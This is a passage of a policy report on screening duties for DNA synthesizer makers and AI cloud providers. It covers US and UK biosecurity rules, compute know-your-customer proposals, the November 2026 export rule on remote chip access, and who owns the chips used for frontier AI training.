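The laboratory has to get its synthesizer from someone else, whereas the plumber needs no special equipment to leave an employer. The synthesizer's manufacturer can check the buyer and design the machine to check each job. Regulators have focused on the manufacturer since they began to worry about these machines.

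### American rules that follow federal money

The White House science office issued a screening framework in April 2024. Laboratories with federal life-sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that complied with the framework, according to *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), machine makers had to verify that buyers were legitimate, keep records of orders, report potentially illegitimate ones and protect their systems against intrusion. From October 2026 they would also have had to build sequence screening into the machines.

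A maker of benchtop synthesizers could ignore the framework without breaking the law, and would lose only the customers who wanted to buy its machines with federal grants. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that the framework imposed no requirements on makers or customers outside federally funded research. Even for federally funded research, the government relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance.

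In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. The government will phase in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

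The policy still applies through federal funding, but the checks are much stricter. Grant recipients may buy DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards and test whether screening services meet them. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

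The main change for machine makers is that new machines must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorized. NIST will set conditions for limited offline use. The authorization requirement restores a check on each sequence, as if the laboratory were still ordering from a supplier. Screening customers at the sale could not do that, because it happens once and the machine may run for years.

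The penalties fall mostly on the laboratory. If it violates the policy, it can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. False statements about compliance may also lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act. So the policy binds anyone who wants federal research money, which universities can hardly do without.

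A privately funded company can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Under the policy, officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but NTI finds no mechanism for doing so. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone because that is easier than running two systems. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut those that do. The new policy therefore only partly meets Kraakman's condition of reliable prevention, especially since the people it most needs to stop are unlikely to apply for federal grants.

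The policy also covers only new machines, not those that laboratories already own, and it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs without requiring them to, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report of an article in *Science*. In that report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many synthesizers already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

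### British guidance and British law

The British government asks more of the makers of synthesis machines than the US government did in 2024, though it describes its guidance as voluntary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) recommends that makers sell only to users whose legitimacy they have verified. It also recommends that they build in sequence screening and a way to confirm who is operating the machine, and keep track of machines that change hands.

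One DSIT recommendation addresses the problem that a seller deals with its customer only once. Some machines run on chemicals that only their manufacturer sells. DSIT asks those manufacturers to check customers who buy the chemicals, even if nobody screened them when they got the machine, and encourages other manufacturers to design their machines the same way. The manufacturer would then deal with its customers regularly, as a bank does with account holders. It could also charge them more, since they couldn't buy the chemicals elsewhere.

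In Britain, binding law falls on the user. Anyone who wants to keep or use material on a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins must first notify the Home Office. This includes harmful DNA that a laboratory has made on its own machine. Breaking the rules on listed pathogens is punishable by up to five years in prison. Certain animal pathogens also require a license. These duties apply to old machines and private laboratories, which the new American policy leaves out, but they depend on users coming forward.

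The tax figures are a reason for caution about relying on a duty to notify, though they don't predict how laboratories would behave. Most laboratories have safety officers, inspectors and reputations to protect, and they gain nothing by hiding ordinary work. The main concern is the rare person who intends harm. A duty to notify would hardly stop that person, but it would let prosecutors bring a charge if they discovered the failure to notify.

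Ministers have considered going further. In February 2026 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament that officials had invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to present the findings of its cost-benefit study of DNA screening (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding, and mandatory regulation. For machine makers, Britain has chosen voluntary guidance and the United States has chosen conditions on research funding.

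### Bills that would bind the machine makers

A US Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to people in the United States, and companies that make or resell equipment for producing it, to screen sequences and verify customers. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Auditors would check compliance, partly by posing as bad customers in surprise tests. A court could order damages of up to $500,000 from an individual or $750,000 from a company.

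The bill would close the gap for privately funded laboratories, but it gives little detail on how the duty to screen would work for synthesizer makers. A company that sells DNA can screen each order because it receives the order. The bill places the same duty on a company that sells synthesizers, but Commerce would have to decide whether the machine must check every job and what happens to machines already in use.

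PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a bipartisan House bill on the same subject, introduced at the end of August. Both bills went to committee, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress. A rival House bill, the House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, instead supports voluntary standards, with the stated aim of strengthening biosecurity "without regulation."

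Some companies that would have to comply with mandatory screening rules support them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the issue's momentum in Washington partly to industry support for legal requirements and to security concerns in both parties. Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, which makes sense for a company that already pays for screening and loses business to competitors that don't. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

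### Where the duty goes next

When people start doing for themselves what an intermediary used to do, governments can move the intermediary's duty to those people, move it to whoever sells them the equipment, or build it into the equipment itself. A duty on the people doing the work is the easiest to write into law and covers everyone at once, but the state then has to check them one by one.

Equipment sellers are fewer and easier to inspect than their buyers. A seller can turn away a suspicious buyer, but after the sale it knows little about what the buyer does or who borrows the machine. It can learn more if it is the only supplier of the chemicals the machine uses or keeps a register of later owners, but these measures leave customers with less choice and less privacy.

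A check built into the equipment comes closest to the screening the old supplier did, and some proposals for AI chips rely on the same idea. It also places the greatest burden on honest users. A laboratory has to let a screening service examine designs that may be commercial secrets, and its work may stop when the service is down or flags a harmless sequence. The person the check is meant to restrain also keeps the machine on their own premises, so its maker has to protect the check against tampering for as long as the machine works.

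Timing affects the last two choices more than the first. Britain can immediately require the owner of a ten-year-old synthesizer to notify the Home Office, but the American rule will cover the owner of a similar machine only when they replace it. Every machine sold before the American rule takes effect adds to the number it won't cover.

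## What have cloud providers been asked to check about AI training?

An AI developer can buy the thousands of specialized chips it needs to train a large model or rent them from a cloud provider. A developer that rents depends on an outside supplier, as a laboratory does when it orders DNA. The supplier could identify the developer, record how much computing power it uses and refuse to serve it. Researchers proposed detailed requirements of this kind in 2023. The American government had started work on simpler ones in 2021, aimed at hackers.

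### A bank's checks for rented chips

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers screen their customers, as banks do. Egan and Heim were worried about a gap in American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to know which companies, including American ones, were training the most capable models, so that it could talk to them about the risks.

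Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer buys, high enough to exclude ordinary customers. Providers would gather information on customers above it, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile the government specified. The government could also require a provider to deny service. An office in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

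Egan and Heim thought cloud controls could be more precise than chip controls, because a provider can end a customer's access at any moment, while a seller can't take back an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers because they expected that American providers would lose business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

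*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave providers a longer list of duties, grouped into four roles. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it logs how much computing power each customer uses, so investigators can later connect a harmful model with a company. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and some of what the customer has told the government, such as whether a training run was large enough to need reporting. As an enforcer, it limits or refuses service, for instance to a developer without a required license.

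The last three roles are close to what banks do. The first differs because it protects the customer as well as the public, and a developer might well pay for it even if no rule required it. Heim and colleagues meant all four to supplement rules on the developers themselves. Governments rely heavily on what AI companies report about their own work, and officials could compare those reports with a provider's records.

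### What a provider can see

A provider already knows who pays the bill, though it may not have verified the name. It also knows how many chip-hours it sold (a chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). Egan and Heim point out that providers can use chip-hours to estimate how many calculations a customer ran.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that many developers have used for training, for 30 days and is billed for 7.2 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second (an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of 16-bit numbers). At full speed, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and a large training run might reach 40 percent of full speed, or about 10^25 operations in total. The provider can calculate the upper limit from the bill, without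 looking at the customer's files.

The bill doesn't show what the chips were doing. A customer could use 7.2 million chip-hours to train one large model, to train a hundred small ones, or to run a finished model for the public. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to distinguish these uses using basic technical data they already have about how their hardware is working. Training one large model keeps thousands of chips busy in step for weeks, while the load from public users rises and falls during the day. A customer could try to hide a training run by disguising this pattern, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion among the problems still to solve.

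A provider cannot confirm other facts, such as what material went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless it can inspect the customer's code and data. A bank is similarly limited, since it sees the importer's $40,000 but not the goods. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, though that would need further research.

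A provider also sees only the computing that a customer rents from it. Someone who wants to stay below the threshold can rent from several providers, or through several shell companies, much as people split cash deposits to avoid a bank's $10,000 report. Egan and Heim proposed that providers cooperate with each other and with the government. They wanted officials to explain what customer information competitors may share under antitrust law.

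### Developers that own their machines

In designing their scheme, Egan and Heim assumed that most AI developers would find it impractical to run their own data centers. For developers that do run their own, they suggest that a wide definition of "compute provider" could include in-house computing above the threshold, and that it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their own use. They leave the details to further research.

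Heim and colleagues argue more firmly that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by classing its use of computing power as internal. They would also regulate companies such as Meta that mostly supply computing power to themselves, and they avoid the word "cloud" for the companies they want to regulate because it describes a business model.

A law could adopt that definition but would lose the outside check. A company renting chips to Meta would have its own records and could refuse service. Meta's data-center staff would instead be checking Meta's researchers, and both groups want the model finished. Meta's records could still help an inspector, and the government could punish Meta for falsifying them.

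Outside providers aren't always very independent of AI developers either. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. These providers have also invested in the developers, so by refusing service they would lose a customer and hurt their own investment.

### From hackers to training runs

The US government first wanted cloud providers to identify customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and disappearing before investigators could identify them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and record details such as their names, addresses, means of payment and the internet addresses they connected from.

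President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 added that providers would have to report foreign customers who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the Commerce Department settled on a technical definition, the order applied this to models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster of machines in one data center. No model known at the time had used that many operations.

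Commerce published a single proposed rule containing both duties on January 29, 2024. Providers would have had to set up a customer identification program, make sure their foreign resellers had one, and report covered training runs within 15 days. They would have had to check the identity of even a foreign student renting one small server, but the reporting duty would have applied only to a handful of the world's largest developers.

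A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so American customers would have had to show that they were American, but little more. Commerce relied on an emergency-powers law that concerns foreign threats, the same law the Treasury used against Tornado Cash. The 2023 order required American developers to report their own large training runs, but under a different law. Heim and colleagues wanted Commerce to go further and have providers also record and verify domestic customers who used enough computing power to train a frontier model.

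Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for reporting on AI training. The 2021 order remained, so Commerce could still have finalized the identity checks, but it had not done so two years after proposing the rule.

### If you can't buy it, can you rent it?

Export law offered another way to regulate cloud providers, but for years the officials in charge interpreted it as not covering them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that needed a license to ship a chip to Beijing therefore didn't need one to let someone in Beijing use the same chip remotely in Singapore.

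The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clear authority over such access (text and House debate in the Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill covers a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would not require providers to screen anyone until Commerce wrote rules under it.

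Representative Bill Huizenga told the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Democrats supported the bill too. Representative Gabe Amo complained that the administration had dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan for AI chips, without replacing it. He also complained that there were no clear or consistent safeguards against remote access.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists no Senate action since the bill was referred to the Banking Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version, *S. 3519* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which went to the same committee in December 2025. Neither bill has become law, and like the CLARITY Act, both will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

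The two versions define cloud services differently. The Senate bill covers infrastructure as a service, where the customer rents the machines and runs its own software on them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that a customer could fall outside the bill by training the same model on a managed platform, where the provider also runs the software. The customer might only have to switch to another product from the same company. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms to the definition.

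The House definition seems broad enough to include finished software used over the internet, so it could let the bureau control who may use an American AI model as well as who may rent the chips to train one. IAPS sees this as a chance for Congress to say what the bureau may do, but warns against sweeping authority over ordinary software. The Commerce Secretary has already relied on rules about military intelligence to tell Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere.

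### The rule of November 2026

The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. On November 19, 2026 an interim final rule took effect, which means that companies must obey it while the government takes comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

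The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gets around the old position on cloud computing by regulating the chip. A company needs a license to export an advanced AI chip, or to transfer it between or within foreign countries, if it knows that a data center will use the chip to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bureau decides applications case by case.

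Chip exporters and data centers must examine both direct and indirect ownership. For example, if a Japanese company orders 4,000 chips for a data center near Osaka, the seller has to ask who will use them. If the company plans to rent 1,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm, the seller needs a license because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese. Tracing ownership is harder than checking the address on an invoice, and banks have the same trouble identifying beneficial owners.

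If the Japanese company had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips but signs up the subsidiary a year later, the duty falls on the data center's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer. The duty can outlast the sale because the US government claims authority over the chip wherever it goes. A maker of DNA synthesizers who checks a buyer only once has no such continuing authority over the machine. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) adds that building the chip into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain a small share of American parts, but this one does not.

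A data center that was already serving such customers has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue doing so. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions." This threat is serious mainly for companies that need to keep buying new American chips. Morrison Foerster also calls the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, would give future controls a stronger legal basis.

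The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. A Chinese shopping company can therefore keep renting chips for its recommendations. But companies can use the same kinds of chips for language models, so the operator has to find out what its customer is doing with them, which it can't learn from the customer's bill.

Sellers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are, because the bureau thinks buyers there are too likely to pass the chips on. Commerce says it may penalize governments that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from their countries, to discourage other countries from becoming the next place to rent chips. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers they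 could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

### What 12 million units of performance means

The rule treats computing power as significant above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance," or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its speed is then multiplied by 8 instead of 16, so its TPP is about the same.

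The limit is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 divided by 15,800), so the Osaka data center's 1,000 H100s for the Chinese subsidiary exceed it. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole, including over digital links. Two linked sites with 700 H100s each would count as 1,400 and exceed the limit, but an operator could treat unrelated sites separately. A customer might therefore spread its business across unconnected data centers, but it would struggle to train one large model on all of them, and connecting them to do so might make them linked. Morrison Foerster expects the method for combining sites' totals to be a major subject in the comments, which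 are due by January 19, 2027.

At this limit of 760 H100s, a developer would need about ten and a half years to reach the 10^26 operations in the 2023 order. The chips perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at full speed, or 3 × 10^17 at 40 percent utilization, so 10^26 operations would take 3.3 × 10^8 seconds at the lower rate. Training with 8-bit numbers might halve the time. To finish in 90 days with 16-bit numbers, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, 43 times the limit.

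The November rule thus covers far smaller customers than Biden's 2023 order would have. That order was meant to inform the government about a few exceptional training runs, whereas the new rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from obtaining useful amounts of American computing power, whether to train models or to run them. IAPS cites reports that China might already have remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its total supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent.

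A limit on capacity is also easier to apply, because the operator only has to count the chips a customer can use at one time, not add up months of work or guess at utilization. It is cruder because it ignores how long and how heavily the chips are used. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend is over the limit, but one who keeps 700 busy for five years is under it, even though the second can do hundreds of times as much work.

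### Privacy and the bill

With customer screening, cloud providers would give the government information about their own customers. They hold more sensitive material than most banks, because a developer's rented machines may contain unreleased products, or medical records and private messages used as training data. Even usage records can be revealing, since anyone who learned that a company had just tripled its rented chips could guess that a large model was coming. Some cloud providers also compete with their customers in AI.

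American customers might have little constitutional protection for such records. A prosecutor could argue that the Supreme Court's reasoning about bank records in *Miller* also covers records of chip-hours. But the court limited that reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally required a warrant for a week or more of phone-location records, even though the phone company held them. Nobody knows whether courts would treat records of AI training like bank records or like phone-location records.

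Egan and Heim reply that providers already have the usage information they need, so control over quantities requires no trade-off with privacy. This is convincing about measurement, since providers count chip-hours to bill customers. It is less convincing about reporting, because a customer who accepts that Amazon knows its chip-hours may still object when Amazon reports them to the Commerce Department.

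How intrusive a rule is depends largely on how many customers it covers. Heim and colleagues focus on customers whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, few of whom are private individuals. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to collect identity details from every foreign customer, though nearly all of them could not afford to train a frontier model. Those checks might have helped against hackers, but most of the intrusion would have been unrelated to AI training.

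The reply also fails once a rule depends on what the customer is doing. The exemption for recommender systems already requires providers to know something about this, and a duty to confirm safety tests would require them to know much more. Heim and colleagues accept that confidentiality will become harder to protect as governments give providers more duties. They also warn that foreign customers, including governments, may avoid American providers that report on them.

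### Whom the rules leave out

These measures overlap little. For each of five developers, the table shows whether someone would have to check the training because of its size or the customer's identity.

| Developer | Heim and colleagues' proposal | Commerce's 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company using its own machines in the United States | Yes, but it would check itself | No | No |
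| American company renting from an American provider | Yes, above a threshold | Only to confirm that it is American | No |
| French company renting from an American provider in the United States | Yes, above a threshold | Yes | No |
| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s from an American provider in the United States | Yes, if the threshold is low enough | Yes | Apparently not |
| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s from a Japanese provider in Japan | Only if Japan adopts similar rules | No | Yes |

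The fourth case is odd because the bureau writes that the November rule applies to data centers "wherever located," but a company needs the license only for an export or a transfer abroad. An American provider that buys a chip and installs it in Ohio does neither. The bureau's own summary refers to overseas data centers. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to rent American chips in Ohio than in Japan, unless another restriction applies to it. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce close that gap, because it covers a foreign person's remote use of a controlled chip wherever the chip is.

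A Chinese company gains nothing under these rules by moving in-house with American chips, because sellers already needed a license to supply them, even to its data centers outside China. An American developer can own its machines without facing either control, because it has no provider to screen it and is neither a foreign customer nor the recipient of an export. If it builds a data center in Brazil or Malaysia, it can still receive chips there without the new country license, as long as the required reports reach the government. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the November rule as adding scrutiny to sales to third-party data centers abroad. An American company that trains a frontier model in its own building at home uses no third party, and no rule Commerce has proposed or issued for cloud providers would require anyone to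 check that training run.

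## How much frontier AI training still runs on someone else's cloud?

At the end of 2025, about half of the computing power that the leading American AI developers used belonged to other companies. This share comes from adding up the estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It covers all the developers' computing, because nobody publishes a figure for training alone.

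Epoch AI measures the chips each developer uses in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Its median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost everything they used. Meta's lab rented perhaps 91,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the rest belonged to the developers' parent companies. Rented chips therefore made up 49 percent of the five developers' total, though given the uncertainty in the estimates, the share could be roughly 40 to 60 percent.

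Of these five developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic fit Egan and Heim's assumption that most would not run their own data centers.

### Training is only part of the load

Developers also use their chips to run finished models for the public and to test ideas. OpenAI split its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, most of its R&D computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

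The rented share of R&D computing alone is probably near half. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 900,000 H100 equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025 and that DeepMind had on the order of a million, though its evidence for DeepMind is weak.

It is harder to find out where a particular model was trained. According to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, public data on which developers use which training hardware is relatively scarce. A data center's size doesn't show whether a particular model was trained there, because one site can run many jobs for several users at once. For most developers, the best available evidence is who owns and runs the chips they generally use.

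### Developers that own their chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, and that about three-quarters of it is in TPUs, chips that Google designs. Around half of Google's machine-learning computing in 2025 served Google Cloud, according to Google's chief financial officer. Some of that ran Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind used 46 percent of Google's working chips, with a plausible range from a third to two-thirds.

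Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of its own H100s and had built a cluster of 100,000 by late 2024. It uses roughly half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. In 2025 Meta also reportedly agreed to buy about $47 billion of cloud computing from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius over several years, though little of that capacity was running by the end of the year.

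Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other developers and also train their own models. Microsoft announced in August 2025 that it had trained a large language model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on both Nvidia chips and its own Trainium chips. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power use leave out both companies, so it is unclear how much of their hardware goes to their own models. Microsoft also rents computing power from others. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 45 percent of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

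SpaceXAI built its Colossus data centers in Memphis for its own models. In 2026 it began renting capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. Colossus 1 therefore now has an outside company between the developer and the chips, which it did not have when SpaceXAI used it for its own models.

### Developers that rent

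OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It rents even at the flagship site of Stargate, its data-center program, which Quartz (2026) describes as a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank. At that site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, and Oracle installs and runs the chips and rents them to OpenAI. Abilene had about 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

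The largest site on that list, at about 1,037 megawatts, is the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its Trainium chips made up roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rents computing power from Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies. It uses its own software to assign work to each provider's chips, so no single provider could calculate Anthropic's total computing use from its own billing records.

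Anthropic disclosed much of this in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the $482 million the company spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year with $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun. OpenAI has made no comparable filing, so its contracts are less well known.

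### Chinese developers

Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu run large clouds and train models on their own chips. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had built its own clusters. DeepSeek trained the model it released in December 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia chips.

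Export controls have also given Chinese developers a reason to rent abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers owned by non-Chinese companies. If so, some of the developers most likely to depend on a foreign provider for frontier training also own a great deal of hardware at home. The American rule of November 2026 targets such arrangements.

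The table gives the position in late 2026, except where it shows an earlier date.

| Developer | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Is there an outside company in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | No, except for capacity rented from SpaceX |
| Meta | Mostly Meta | Mostly Meta | Only for the rented part |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | SpaceX | No |
| Microsoft | Microsoft, and companies it rents from | The same companies | Only for the rented part |
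| Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | No |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | The same companies | Yes |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | Mostly the same companies | Yes, but perhaps not at its planned sites |
| Alibaba, ByteDance (2025) | Themselves in China, other companies abroad | The same companies | Abroad, yes |
| DeepSeek (2024) | Apparently its parent group | Apparently its parent group | Apparently not |

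### Who is left to do the screening

These arrangements fall into four kinds: chips the developer owns and runs, sites built for one developer under a long contract, capacity rented from a provider that also invests in the developer, and capacity rented at arm's length. The kinds overlap; for example, Amazon built the New Carlisle site for Anthropic and also owns Anthropic shares.

No outside company can screen training on chips that a developer owns and runs.

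An arm's-length provider, such as CoreWeave or Oracle for Meta, most resembles a bank, though it may still depend heavily on the customer. In August 2026, Anthropic signed a $10 billion contract with Volta Infra, which was then seven months old, according to *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026). A company that young would presumably find it very hard to turn away such a large customer, even if neither owns shares in the other.

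At a site built for one developer, screening depends on what the outside company does there. At Abilene, Oracle runs the chips and could measure how OpenAI uses them. Other companies supply only a "powered shell," a building with electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings and operates its own chips. Such a landlord knows who the tenant is and how much electricity it uses, and in principle could switch off the power. But it doesn't rent out computing power, so it isn't a cloud provider in the usual sense, and a duty written for cloud providers might not apply to it.

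Anthropic is moving toward this type of site. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Rent under these leases comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Three investments and negotiations show the range of partners:

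- In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in Texas and New York, custom built for it with the company Fluidstack.
- In August 2026 it announced a company called Theseus Infrastructure that will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic. The investment firm Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC will own it (Macquarie (2026) published the announcement).
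- In *The Information's Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*, the news site reports early talks to lease up to a gigawatt directly from a developer that the investment firm Apollo controls.

For screening at such sites, who legally owns the chips matters less than who operates them and can see the work they do. Forkast reports that companies created only to borrow money and hold chips have taken on $71 billion of debt for equipment that Anthropic leases. On paper, an outside company owns those chips, but a company with no engineers on site couldn't tell a training run from any other use, and its lenders want the rent to keep coming.

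### Providers that own part of their customer

Most of Anthropic's current computing comes from companies that have invested in it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion in April and may provide up to $15 billion more. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) describes the terms. Amazon's additional money comes in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, so Amazon's investment grows with the activity it might one day have to screen.

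The providers also expect a great deal of revenue. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). FinCEN's penalties on all financial institutions in fiscal 2025 totaled a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon. Amazon's shares in Anthropic can matter even more in the short run. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* quotes Amazon as reporting a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, primarily from Anthropic stock.

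The agreements limit the investors' influence. Google may own at most 14.99 percent of Anthropic and Amazon at most 12 percent, though each can waive its own cap, and the shares they bought this year carry no votes. These limits protect Anthropic from its suppliers, but they don't make Google and Amazon more willing to report it or refuse it service, because both would still lose money if its shares fell.

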